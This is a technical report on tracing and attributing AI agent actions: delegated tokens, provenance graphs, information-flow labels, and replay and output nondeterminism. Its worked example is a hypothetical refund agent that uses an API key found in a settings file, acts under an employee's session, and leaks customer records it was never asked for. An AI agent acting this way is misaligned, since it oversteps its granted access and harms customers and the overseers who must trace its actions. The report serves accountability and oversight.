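The signature is only as trustworthy as the machine that produces it. SLSA assumes a trusted build platform and warns that work done on the user's side usually happens on an untrusted workstation, as it does when an agent runs on an employee's laptop. SLSA recommends that the platform read build settings from version control rather than accept them from such a machine. An agent could similarly submit its script to a repository, where an ordinary build system would test and install it. Everything after the agent's last edit would then follow a defined process, but the transcript would remain the only account of how the agent arrived at the script. The extra steps would also sacrifice some of the speed that makes agents attractive for small jobs.

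### Shared and borrowed accounts

The investigator has to start from the account that created the webhook, because a webhook isn't a file. The chat service lists an employee as the creator. That entry would look the same whether she created the webhook herself, the refund agent used her open session, or a different agent used her token.

*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a static API key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that has the key can use it. People often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, which is where the refund agent found one. The post also says that people commonly let agents use their logins, and that an agent running commands under a user's account undermines non-repudiation, the ability to hold someone to an action because they can't credibly deny it. If the employee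 denies creating the webhook, nobody can use the log to check.

Infosecurity Magazine names shared service accounts as another obstacle to attribution. Services that many agents share can also hinder attribution, as with the internal package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026.

SC Media advises responders to work backwards from the credential an agent used to whoever delegated it, until they reach the original human authorization. As a test, a company should be able to produce this chain within two minutes for any agent credential in use. With the refund key, the search could lead to the wrong person, because the issuing record might name an engineer who created the key two years ago for another program and has never heard of the Monday report. SC Media warns that teams who don't confirm the chain may restrict the wrong identity, but with a borrowed key, a team could make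 that mistake even after following the chain correctly.

### Delegated tokens, step by step

A delegated token avoids the ambiguity by naming both the person and the agent. It builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service with a limited token instead of the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to trade one token for another, for either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the service that receives the token can't tell the program from the person, while under delegation the program keeps its own identity and acts on the person's behalf.

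In the refund example, the exchange for step 33 could work like this:

1. The finance manager signs in, and the company's login server issues a token that identifies her.
2. The harness starts run 118 and obtains a credential for that run.
3. The harness sends both to the login server, the manager's as the "subject token" and the run's as the "actor token". It asks for a token that is valid only at the chat service and only for creating webhooks.
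4. The login server validates both and applies the company's policy. The manager's token may include a "may_act" entry that says who can act for her.
5. The login server issues a new token that contains both identities.
6. The chat service creates the webhook and logs both identities with it.

The new token would contain something like this:

```json
{
  "aud": "chat-service",
  "sub": "finance-manager",
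  "scope": "create-webhook",
  "nbf": 1788271330,
  "exp": 1788271390,
  "act": { "sub": "office-agent/run-118" }
}
```

"sub" is the person whose authority the token represents, and "act" is the acting party. The two numbers are the start and end of the token's validity, in seconds since 1970. They are 60 seconds apart, as in one of the standard's examples. A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with the token. It also narrows an investigation, because only actions from that minute can be traced to this token.

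The chat service's log would then link the webhook to run 118 for as long as the service keeps the entry, even after the company has deleted its transcript of the run. If the agent had used the employee's token as the subject token, the entry would still list the right run but with the wrong person.

A company could use token exchange everywhere and still have logs that name only people. The actor token is optional, and without one the exchange can only produce impersonation. Even when the harness sends an actor token, the login server decides whether to put both identities in the result.

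The standard also does not require a separate identity for every run. If "act" contained only "office-agent", the log would show which software created the webhook but not which run. An investigator needs an identifier for the specific running copy of the agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes the term "agent instance" for such a copy, which is typically tied to a particular task or conversation.

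Chains of programs are harder to record. Suppose the MCP server exchanges the token again before it contacts the chat service. It then becomes the current actor, and run 118 moves to a second "act" nested inside the first. Jones and colleagues treat such earlier actors as information only and say services must not use them in access decisions. A service that logs only the current actor would record the MCP server and lose the run. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a literature review, describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it. The review placed only two papers in its category for identity and delegation.

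Many agents don't yet use delegation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that they often impersonate users in ways that outside services can't detect, such as by operating a web browser. According to *AI Identity* (2026), companies that apply OAuth to agents unchanged end up with either impersonation or overly broad static keys. The refund run has one case of impersonation and one overly broad static key.

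### Standards and their status

Several drafts are meant to fill the gaps that token exchange leaves. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) defines a consistent form for the "act" claim, partly because several agents can share one registered client program. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) covers chains of actors. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, applies existing standards instead of inventing new ones. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) prevents the agent from accessing the underlying tokens, and *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence of the user's consent.

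| Document | What it offers an investigator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The "act" claim | IETF Proposed Standard |
| McGuinness | The agent's identifier, its issuer and the kind of actor, always in the same place | Internet-Draft of April 2026, with an expiry date of November 1 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Six ways to preserve and check a chain of actors | Internet-Draft of June 2026 |
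| Kasselman and colleagues | A verifiable identity for each agent | Adopted by an IETF working group, whose own draft has replaced it |
| Sweeney | Tamper-evident records of delegation | Internet-Draft of July 2026 |
| Liu and colleagues | Proof of consent alongside the chain | Internet-Draft of July 2026 |

The drafts disagree on where the agent's name belongs. TechStackups, explaining the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, says the user appears in "sub" and the agent in "client_id", the field for the registered client program. McGuinness says "client_id" does not identify the actor. If both conventions spread, an investigator will have to know which one a service followed before reading its log.

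*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that central management of agent identities won't work at scale. It proposes decentralized identifiers, combined with tokens that an agent can pass on only with narrower rights than its own. How to revoke these tokens is still an open question.

The US government is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking whether a demonstration project would be useful. The paper had received more than 600 formal responses by November, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The web page of the responsible NIST center, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", with a draft project description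 yet to come.

Adoption of delegated tokens appears to be low, though firm figures are lacking. The commentary site API Evangelist suggests checking whether a provider can issue a token for a particular delegating user rather than only for a shared integration account, and says few providers pass any of its checks. The chat service in the refund example might well not support the exchange described above.

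### Identity, permission and intention

People often treat evidence of identity, permission or intention as evidence of one of the others. Identity is which run acted and for whom, permission is what the credentials and policies allowed at that moment, and intention is the outcome that a person actually wanted or approved. A perfect token for step 33 would show that run 118 acted for the finance manager and was allowed to create a webhook, but not that she wanted customer records in a channel that contractors can read.

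| Action | Identity in the log | Did the system allow it? | Did the manager ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch full records from the refund system | The API key | Yes | She asked for refunds and did not mention customer details |
| Create a webhook | The employee | Yes | She asked for posts in the channel and did not mention how |
| Schedule a weekly job | The account the agent ran under | Yes | Yes |
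| Read the channel | Each contractor | Yes | She may not have known that they could |

Every action was allowed, but nobody approved the combination. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar case to explain why checking permissions one at a time is not enough. A company might let a program read sensitive data or publish to outsiders, but not both. A system that checks each permission separately will accept both. Only a rule about the combination can exclude the pair, and the refund integration is very nearly such a pair.

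Permission can also be in doubt when the intention is clear, as with the key from the settings file. The refund system accepted the key, but that doesn't show whether the agent was entitled to use it.

To establish what a person intended, an investigator needs a record of what that person approved. Such records are most developed in payment systems. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's protocol for purchases by agents, in which the user's signed authorization includes a hash of the transaction's contents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a more general scheme that ties the user's approval to a standardized description of the operation. *AI Identity* explains another method, in which the login provider sends the approval request to the user's own device, so the approval doesn't pass through the agent.

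These methods suit a payment because the amount and recipient are most of what matters. A request to "create a webhook for the finance channel" would describe step 33 accurately but omit the customer records and the contractors. Asking for approval at every step wouldn't help much. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many requests click "allow" without reading them, and 40 approvals for one refund report could easily cause it.

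NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of requests. For a lasting integration, a single approval could list the fields the integration will post, the channel, who can read that channel and the integration's end date. The best time to ask for this approval would be just before step 38, when the agent has settled most of the design and the job is not yet running. That one approval would be better evidence of the manager's intention than 40 separate ones, if someone checks the script against it.

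### When the agent creates its own credentials

The webhook from step 33 is itself a credential, because anyone who has its address can post to the channel. The address keeps working long after the one-minute token has expired. The Monday messages can therefore be traced only to webhook 5521. The chat service's log entry for the webhook's creation links it to run 118, if the service still has that entry.

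A new account could be harder to trace. If the agent had registered with an outside service using a company email address, the service would have recorded an ordinary new customer. An investigator following the delegations back would reach this account and find no delegation before it.

Zhu and Wang show that authorizing the step that creates a credential doesn't determine what the credential allows. The same authorized request to a cloud provider can return a machine with narrow read access to data or one with much broader access, and the transaction record can be identical in both cases. Spending limits don't solve this, because an agent can register several free accounts, or get a refund for a purchase and keep the credential.

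They propose quarantining each new credential, account or agent. A broker, a program between the agent and the outside services, receives it and stores the secret. The broker checks with the provider what it can do, then decides whether the run may use it. The agent gets only a reference, and the broker checks every later use. This also produces a record linking each new credential to the grant it came from.

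In tests across five kinds of resources, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a separate test with containers on a local machine, none of 16 unsafe sequences led to an unauthorized start. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases themselves, no model chose the actions, and the tests used no real payments or online accounts. The results show that the rules work as designed on those cases, but not how a real agent would behave under them.

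Zhu and Wang also compared the 39 fields their system uses with 32 records and other structures from public protocols and a benchmark. No single one supplied all 39 fields, so a company couldn't get the same protection by saving the records that such protocols already produce.

The quarantine covers only routes that pass through the broker. Zhu and Wang exclude general command-line use and direct network access, which the refund agent used for most of its work. The broker could have caught the webhook at step 33, because the request went through an MCP server, but it would have missed a token that the script requested directly.

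Tracing a credential also doesn't cancel it. Jones and colleagues note that exchanging a token creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the manager's token might not cancel those derived from it. Sweeney's draft proposes cascading revocation, in which cancelling one grant also cancels everything below it. Shared agents complicate this, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme in which such an agent keeps its access as long as one independent authorization remains valid. In the refund case, even if the company cancelled the manager's token and every token derived from it, the API key and the webhook would still work, and the next post would go out on Monday.

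## How is a lineage graph built from logs, and what does it prove?

A lineage graph shows provenance. Its nodes are artifacts and actions, and its edges link each one to what it came from. To build one from logs, a person or program has to work out which earlier outputs each action used. Some of these edges are nearly certain and others are guesses, but they can look the same in a drawing.

Suppose the refund company did keep its transcript. The identifiers described in the previous section may already show that run 118 made the script, the webhook and the job, but they don't show why the script fetches customer details. To find that out, an investigator needs to know what went into the script.

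### From a list of events to a graph

Building a lineage graph starts with identifying the artifacts. A transcript entry typically contains a tool call, its arguments and its result. Wang and colleagues split this record into the call, which is an event with an actor and a time, and the result, which is an artifact whose content can be compared with other content. At step 14, the command that opened the settings file becomes one node and the text it returned becomes another. The API key in that text may need its own node, since it is the only part that matters later.

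The next task is to match outputs with later inputs. Wu and colleagues, whose system AgentTrails builds graphs from existing transcripts, use this basic rule: draw an edge from artifact e, which call j produced, to call i if

K(e) ∩ refs(i) ≠ ∅ and j < i.

K(e) is the set of strings that identify the artifact, such as its ID, file name or web address, and refs(i) is the set of references in the arguments of call i. The edge exists if the two sets share at least one string. For example, the chat service returns the address of webhook 5521 at step 33, and the scheduler entry from step 38 contains the same address. The condition j < i prevents an artifact from feeding into an earlier call. It also keeps loops out of the graph, because each repeated action gets a new node.

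One file can appear in the logs under several names. The agent might create "post_refunds.py", test it as "./post_refunds.py" and schedule it under its full path. If the graph treats these as three files, it won't connect the scheduled job to the script the agent created. The opposite mistake is to merge two versions of a file because they share a name, which would make an early test look as if it had run the final script. A hash of the file after each change would distinguish the versions, provided the harness recorded one.

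The last task is to attach actions to runs. The harness's run number covers the 40 steps but not the Monday posts, so an investigator has to link the posts to run 118 through the ID of webhook 5521.

### Recording edges during the run

Software can reduce the guesswork by recording inputs and outputs while the agent works. Souza and colleagues do this with PROV-AGENT, their extension of the W3C PROV model, which adds more specific node types to the three basic ones.

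| PROV type | What PROV-AGENT adds |
|---|---|
| Agent | AI agent |
| Activity | Workflow, task, tool execution, model invocation |
| Entity | Prompt, response, data from the field of work, data on where a task ran, data on its use of processors and disks |

The graph links each model invocation to the prompt and particular model it used, and to the response it generated. If a tool relied on that response, a wasInformedBy relation links the tool execution to the model invocation. Someone can follow these links from a tool's result back to the exact prompt behind it.

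Souza and colleagues implemented the model in Flowcept, an open-source system that collects provenance from programs as they run. A developer adds one line of code above each tool's function, and Flowcept records the function's inputs and outputs. The developer also calls the language model through a wrapper, which records the prompt, the response, and the model's name and settings.

Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors collect data as the printer builds a part layer by layer. A physics model predicts how possible control decisions would affect the coming layers, and an analysis routine scores each option. An agent then asks GPT-4o to choose one, and the prompt can include the agent's earlier decisions. A part can have thousands of layers, so a mistake at layer 2 could affect many later choices.

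An engineer who finds the decision for layer 2 surprising can trace it back to the tool execution that produced it, then to the model invocation, and retrieve the prompt and response. A second query continues back through the scores and the physics model to the sensor data and the settings the scientist entered. A third finds every later decision that used this one. Without the graph, the engineer would have to search separate logs from the printer, the supercomputer and the cloud service.

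Souza and colleagues ran these queries on a workflow that mimics the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They showed that the queries can be run, but did not measure how many edges were wrong or missing, or how much the recording slowed the workflow. The queries also start from a bad decision that someone has already noticed, so the evaluation did not test whether the graph helps people notice one.

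The printing workflow is also an easier case than the refund run. Its steps repeat for each layer and its tools are functions that people wrote, so developers know where to put the recorder. In the refund run, a recorder on the command-line tool would capture the command that wrote the script, but the forum page could affect that command only through the model. The graph would show that the model invocation used a prompt containing the forum page and the rest of the context, but not which parts of the prompt affected the command.

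### Inferring edges from an existing transcript

AgentTrails builds its graph from transcripts that nobody prepared for the purpose. It first draws edges where identifiers match exactly. It then looks for weaker signs of a connection, such as shared values, search terms or column names, and stores these as candidate edges. Finally, a language model reviews the draft graph and proposes changes. The software accepts a change only if the nodes exist, the order of events is possible and the edge joins the right types of node. Exact edges, candidates and the model's changes are kept distinguishable, so a reader can check how each edge was added.

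Wu and colleagues demonstrate the system on a physics problem about a hypothetical hydrogen atom. The transcript lists the agent's calculations in the order they happened, while the graph shows that several quantities feed into one constant, two energy calculations use that constant, and the final answer depends on both calculations. A reader can check the reasoning by following the edges. This case is favourable because the tools accept structured inputs and return numbers. The refund run is less so, because one command-line argument can contain an entire script.

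AgentTrails can also combine the graphs of several runs. In an example from gene research, the runs with lower scores contained extra calls off the main path. An investigator could use the same method to compare the refund run with other runs of the same task. If only one run read the forum page, the page would be worth examining, though it wouldn't necessarily be the cause of an unusual result in that run.

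Wu and colleagues have begun a proper test of the system by marking 234 dependencies by hand in ten transcripts. They call the preliminary results promising but give no accuracy figure, and say a full evaluation is under way. They have not assessed the system on very long transcripts.

Wang and colleagues' survey sorts edges by origin. The harness emits "instrumented" edges during the run, a person or a model assigns "inferred" edges afterwards, and "declared" edges are the agent's own claims, such as a citation it wrote. A log can directly record that an action used or generated something, but in their scheme it always takes inference to establish that the action *depended* on something, meaning it would have been different otherwise, however detailed the log is.

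For an audit, Wang and colleagues advise logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on being able to rerun the agent and on careful human annotation. Recording every word the model produces as a separate event would cost more and still not establish dependence. Most of the other methods they review also cover only part of the problem. For example, Agent-Sentry tracks the sources of values in sensitive tool arguments, while TRAIL provides annotated transcripts for locating errors. None of the benchmarks in their catalog tests a complete chain of provenance.

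### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow tracking instead builds lineage by attaching labels, such as "refund system", to pieces of data. Every operation passes the labels of its inputs to its output. If a program adds up ten refunds with this label, the total has the label too. Security engineers mainly use such labels to block actions, such as sending confidential data outside a company. An investigator can use the labels on a message as a list of sources that may have contributed to it.

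Labels can also record influence that involves no copying. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that work on many requests over time, a step that runs only under some condition gets that condition's labels. If an agent's plan sends an alert only when a customer's file contains a complaint, the alert gets the file's label even if it quotes nothing from the file.

In ordinary code, a tracker can follow a value from one instruction to the next. No such instructions describe how a language model gets from its prompt to its answer, so the usual solution is to merge all the labels:

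L(output) = L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the pieces of text in the context, and L gives the labels of each piece. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which presents a system called Fides, uses this rule and calls it sound but possibly too conservative. The rule is sound because it never leaves out a labelled source that contributed. But by step 26 the refund script would have the labels of everything in the context, including the forum page, the settings file and the package's documentation, which is dependency explosion again.

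The share of these labels that is wrong depends on the question being asked. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) examined whether input to a model could pass through its answer and reach a particular dangerous operation in the surrounding program. Treating every input as able to do so identified every real connection, but only 31.2% of the reported connections were real. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, asked only whether an input reached the model's answer. In programs from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, 12% to 14% of inputs did not reach the answer, so merging labels would be right about 86% to 88% of the time. In both studies, the inputs were slots that a developer had put in a prompt. An agent's context also contains whatever it has read, so a larger share of its labels may be wrong.

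Xu and colleagues try to remove the wrong labels by examining attention, the mechanism most language models use to carry information between positions in the text. They prove that, to a first approximation, a small change to an input can affect the answer only through attention to that input. The label of any input that received no attention could therefore be removed, but in practice every input receives some. An input the model doesn't use, such as a line that separates two passages, can also receive a lot of attention.

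Their tool, Sightline, therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use. When they set it to miss about 1% of true connections, it removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model. It takes a fraction of a second per model call and needs only the recorded text, because an openly available model can stand in for a closed one. An investigator could in principle apply it to step 26 if the log preserved the full context. However, the 1% is an average over many calls similar to those used to adjust the tool, so it is not the probability that the tool is wrong about the forum page.

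### The refund graph, edge by edge

In the refund graph, the edges that matter run from the agent's sources through the script and the scheduled job to the Monday messages. The table grades each one by its evidence. "Recorded" means a system logged the connection itself, "matching content" means the same identifier or string appears at both ends, and "inferred by a model" means a language model judged the two ends to be related.

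| From | To | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 118 | Script | Transcript entry for the call that wrote the file | Recorded |
| Settings file | Script | The same API key in both | Matching content |
| Package | Script | The script loads the package by name | Matching content |
| Script | Scheduled job | The scheduler entry contains the script's path | Matching content |
| Webhook | Scheduled job | The scheduler entry contains the webhook's address | Matching content |
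| Webhook | Monday message | The chat service lists webhook 5521 with each post | Recorded |
| Forum sample | Request for customer details | Both fetch whole customer records, in different words | Inferred by a model |

An API key is a long random string, so two copies of it are almost certainly not a coincidence. If the agent encountered the key only in the settings file, an investigator can safely say the script's key came from there.

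The link from the forum sample to the leaked customer details is much weaker. The sample might fetch "the full customer record for each order", while the script requests "all customer fields for each refund". The phrases are similar, but the script's wording could just as well come from the package's manual or the model's training. It would help if the agent had written in a script comment that it adapted the forum sample, but that would be a declared edge, the kind Wang and colleagues consider weakest.

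A claim based on a chain of edges is only as well supported as the weakest edge. The path from the script to the Monday messages is well supported, so the investigator can say with confidence that this script caused the leak. The claim that the forum page caused the leak also relies on the inferred edge, so it is less certain. If the final report shows all seven edges as identical lines, readers can't tell that the two claims differ in support.

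Researchers also name the grades differently. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) sorts the edges of a lineage graph into "observed", "declared" and "inferred". Its declared edges come from extra logging that developers have added, so they may be quite reliable, whereas Wang and colleagues use "declared" for an agent's claims about itself. Anyone who combines graphs from different tools has to check what each grade means.

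### "Was in the context" does not mean "caused"

Even an observed edge, in Zhao's sense, shows only that two steps accessed the same thing. The log doesn't establish that the later step relied on it, so the software that builds the graph needs a rule for linking steps, and a different rule produces a different graph from the same log. For one set of database tasks, Zhao linked each important change to every earlier read, because the log didn't show which reads the change had used. For coding tasks, Zhao linked each use of a file to the most recent earlier use of that file.

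Zhao also tested whether the choice of edges mattered for predicting which runs would fail. For each run in six collections of agent runs, Zhao made a rewired graph in which every step kept its number of dependencies but the edges pointed to different earlier steps. Across the six collections, the real graphs did not predict failure reliably better than the rewired ones. The real edges could still be right, because the prediction used only four summary measures of each graph, two of which can't change when the edges are rewired. But the result shows that a graph can be useful for prediction without its individual edges being right, so good predictions are poor evidence about any particular edge.

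*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly, using 400 scenarios in which an agent reads text from an untrusted source and later takes a sensitive action. In half of them, the text is meant to influence the action. The paper's comparison method, based on Fides, treated a path from the source to the action as strong evidence of influence. It flagged 108 of the 200 scenarios with influence and 106 of the 200 without, which is no better than chance. (Fides was designed to block risky actions, where false alarms may be acceptable.) In the refund case, "the agent read the forum page before it wrote the script" is much the same kind of evidence.

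### A missing edge does not prove independence

The simplest reason for a missing edge is a missing record, but edges can be missing even when the logs are complete. Software that compares wording draws an edge only when the similarity score reaches a threshold. Cai and colleagues normally required at least 0.60, so a pair scoring 0.59 would get no edge from that comparison. The comparison could also miss an idea the agent took from the forum page, such as fetching the records one by one, if the script expresses it in completely different words.

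Removing an input to see whether the answer changes can also fail to show whether that input mattered. Suppose the forum page and the package's manual both recommend fetching whole records. If the investigator removes either one, the agent still writes the same script because the other gives the same advice. Each source looks irrelevant, although the script depends on the advice they share. Xu and colleagues found that removing one input at a time worked badly on duplicated content. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored between 54.0 and 68.8 at separating inputs that mattered from those that did not, compared with at least 99.0 for Sightline.

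Methods that measure the effect of very small changes to an input have a different weakness. Their signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the word it chose. If the model is 99.9% certain, the signal is multiplied by 0.001 and may disappear, even if that input was the reason for the certainty. Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, an open model, gave its chosen word a probability above 99% for one in five outputs.

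An investigator who finds no edge should say which methods they tried and what those methods can detect. For example, they could report "no shared string longer than 20 characters", which someone else can check. They would need much more evidence to claim that the forum page had no influence.

### How accurate are inferred edges?

Cai and colleagues report some of the few available figures for lineage across a whole agent run. Their tool, NeuroTaint, examines a transcript after the run. It labels outside sources and saves the labels with anything the agent stores in memory, so a note from one session keeps its source's label in later ones. For each sensitive action in the transcript, the tool looks for exact matches with the labeled sources, then for similar meaning. If it finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would have acted the same way without the source.

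| Evidence needed to find the connection | Scenarios | Found |
|---|---|---|
| A unique marker, added to the source beforehand and copied unchanged | 15 | 15 |
| Shared strings | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| Similar meaning in one part of a long document | 15 | 15 |
| Effect on a decision, with no shared content | 40 | 37 |

Overall, the tool found 187 of the 200 connections and reported 16 false ones, so about 92% of the connections it reported were real. The false ones came mostly from scenarios in which the action only shared a topic with the source, or in which the model could have already known the content. Both descriptions fit the forum sample, so the tool is least reliable for the connection that matters most in the refund case.

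The 92% also depends on the mix of test scenarios, half of which contained a real connection. Such connections are much rarer in an actual transcript. Suppose an investigator used a tool with the same error rates to check all 780 possible edges of the refund run, of which five are real. The tool would raise false alarms on 8% of the other 775, so it would report about 62 false edges along with the five real ones, and only about 7% of the reported edges would be real. The actual result could be better, because many of the test scenarios were deliberately difficult and most pairs of steps in a transcript are obviously unrelated. Still, it is sensible to check only a few important sources against a few important actions, as NeuroTaint does.

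In this test, Cai and colleagues labelled a scenario as a connection if the text was meant to influence the action, without establishing that it did so in a particular run. When they changed the model that operated the agent, the share of intended connections that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% with GPT-4.1 mini to 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. They explain that stronger models may stop before the sensitive action, so some of the "missed" connections probably never existed. The check for effects on decisions has a similar limit, because it relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done instead of running the agent again.

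In Xu and colleagues' figures, an input counts as reaching the answer if the answer visibly reflects the input's content, or if that content determined a decision or the format. This definition is reasonable for tracking data through a program, but it covers a single model call, and the forum page may have affected the refund script through several.

Most real transcripts have no correct answers to compare a graph with. Zhao notes that no collection of agent runs has reliable labels, at scale, for what each step relied on. The 234 edges that Wu and colleagues marked by hand are a start, but they include only visible reuse of earlier outputs, so even a set like this could miss an influence like the forum page's.

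## Can replay or recorded reasoning show why the agent acted?

A lineage graph doesn't show whether the forum page led the refund agent to fetch customer details. If the transcript survives, an investigator can also run the agent again without the page or read the reasoning the model wrote while deciding. Running it again can show that the page makes such a leak more likely, but not that it caused the leak in run 118. The written reasoning can suggest a cause, but models often leave out things that influenced them, and many transcripts contain no reasoning text.

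### Replay and re-execution

Replay means stepping through a run with its recorded outputs and results, without calling the model. Re-execution means calling the model again from a recorded state to see what it does. Many researchers use "replay" for both, so readers have to check which one a finding is based on.

An investigator who replayed the refund run could see the context at step 26, rebuild each version of the script and run it on test data. Replay can also test the record. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) repeats every recorded action in a simulated office and compares each result with the recording, byte for byte. A mismatch in the refund case would mean the record was incomplete or that something outside it had changed. But the model's outputs are fixed in a replay, so a replay can't show what the agent would have done if it had read a different page.

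Re-execution can, but it needs more than most companies keep.

| What re-execution needs | In the refund run | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context | Instructions, tool descriptions and history as the model received them | The harness shortened the history and saved only the full version |
| Model version | The version that answered at that step | The provider has updated or withdrawn it, a problem that also arose in the Hugging Face case |
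| Sampling settings | How much randomness the software allowed | Nobody recorded them, or the provider doesn't let customers set them |
| Tool results | The forum page, the settings file, the output of tests | The new run asks for something the old run never requested |
| State of the outside world | The refund system, the chat service and the disk at that moment | All three have changed since |

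Connecting the agent to the live systems would supply the missing tool results, but the agent might then create a second webhook and post customer data again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method for re-executing agents that does not cover real tools with side effects and instead uses imitations that return reproducible results. The refund company would also need test copies of the refund system and the chat service, filled with data like that in the originals.

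### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Even with everything in the table, the agent may act differently the second time. One reason is the deliberate randomness in how language models generate text. A model produces one token at a time (here, a token is a word or part of a word, not an access credential). For each position, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so in theory the output should never vary.

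In practice it does vary, because of how computers round numbers. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to the much larger number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's calculations contain many sums, and if two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first.

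*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, attributes the varying answers mainly to changes in batch size. Many engineers had instead blamed the order in which a chip's parallel processors happen to finish. A server processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same request in the same batch would get the same answer each time, but the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can't control or see. To repeat step 26 exactly, an investigator would need to know how many other requests the provider was handling when the step first ran.

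The company tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

### What repeatable output costs

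Thinking Machines Lab replaced the routines that do these sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the server was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new routines and 42 seconds after some improvement.

Later work has reduced the overhead. SGLang, a program for running models on a server, adopted the routines the same month, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an overhead of about 34% for SGLang and describes exact reproducibility as a solvable engineering problem, not a fundamental limit.

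An average slowdown can hide how much one request for repeatable output slows other users' requests. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests at once. It produced 931 tokens per second when no request needed repeatable output, but only 415 when one did, because all 11 then had to use slower routines. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then rechecks the tokens in groups of fixed size. If a token fails the check, the server returns to the last good one and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need repeatable output skip the check.

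Providers often split a large model across several chips, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that the number of chips, like batching, can change the output. The paper presents its own routines to prevent this.

None of this helps much with a run that has already happened. If the refund agent used an ordinary server, switching on repeatable output afterwards would give the investigator the same answer every time, but it might not be the answer the agent received. The provider would have to use a system with repeatable output from the start, and Gond and colleagues suggest that such systems are used mostly for debugging and verification.

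### How far a second run drifts

Small differences add up over a long run. Suppose each step of the refund run has a 95% chance of recurring if all the steps before it did. The chance that the whole path recurs is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or about 13%. Even at 99% per step it would be only 67%. The 95% is an assumption, but the calculation explains how a model can look very consistent at each step and still rarely take the same route twice.

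The same arithmetic applies to tokens. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) calls language models nearly deterministic and cites a finding that more than 98% of tokens match when someone regenerates an output with fixed settings. But if each token matched with a probability of 0.98, a 100-token passage would match completely only about 13% of the time. The paper still proposes regenerating a recorded output to check whether it came from the stated model. For ordinary prose, it requires a similarity of only 0.10. Outputs from different providers' models scored 0.114 on average, so a typical output from the wrong model would pass.

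Measurements on agents support the general picture. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents repairing software, with ten runs per task for each setup. Two runs of the same task usually differed within the first 1% of their text. For one agent, the first difference typically came at token 5 with the usual temperature and at token 56 with temperature 0, so the stricter setting delayed the split without preventing it. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed in a few harmless words about how to search the code. One run searched a single file and inserted its change in the wrong place. The other searched the whole folder and solved the task. (*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* reports perfect repeatability for agents that write code, which is hard to reconcile with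 these results.)

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 on 19 office-type tasks, ten times each. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity across runs was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the values the agents passed to them. For vaguely worded requests, the similarity of the values fell to 0.52. In the refund run, the list of fields to fetch is one of these values, and "post last week's refunds" is fairly vague. A second run might well use the same tools in the same order but request different fields.

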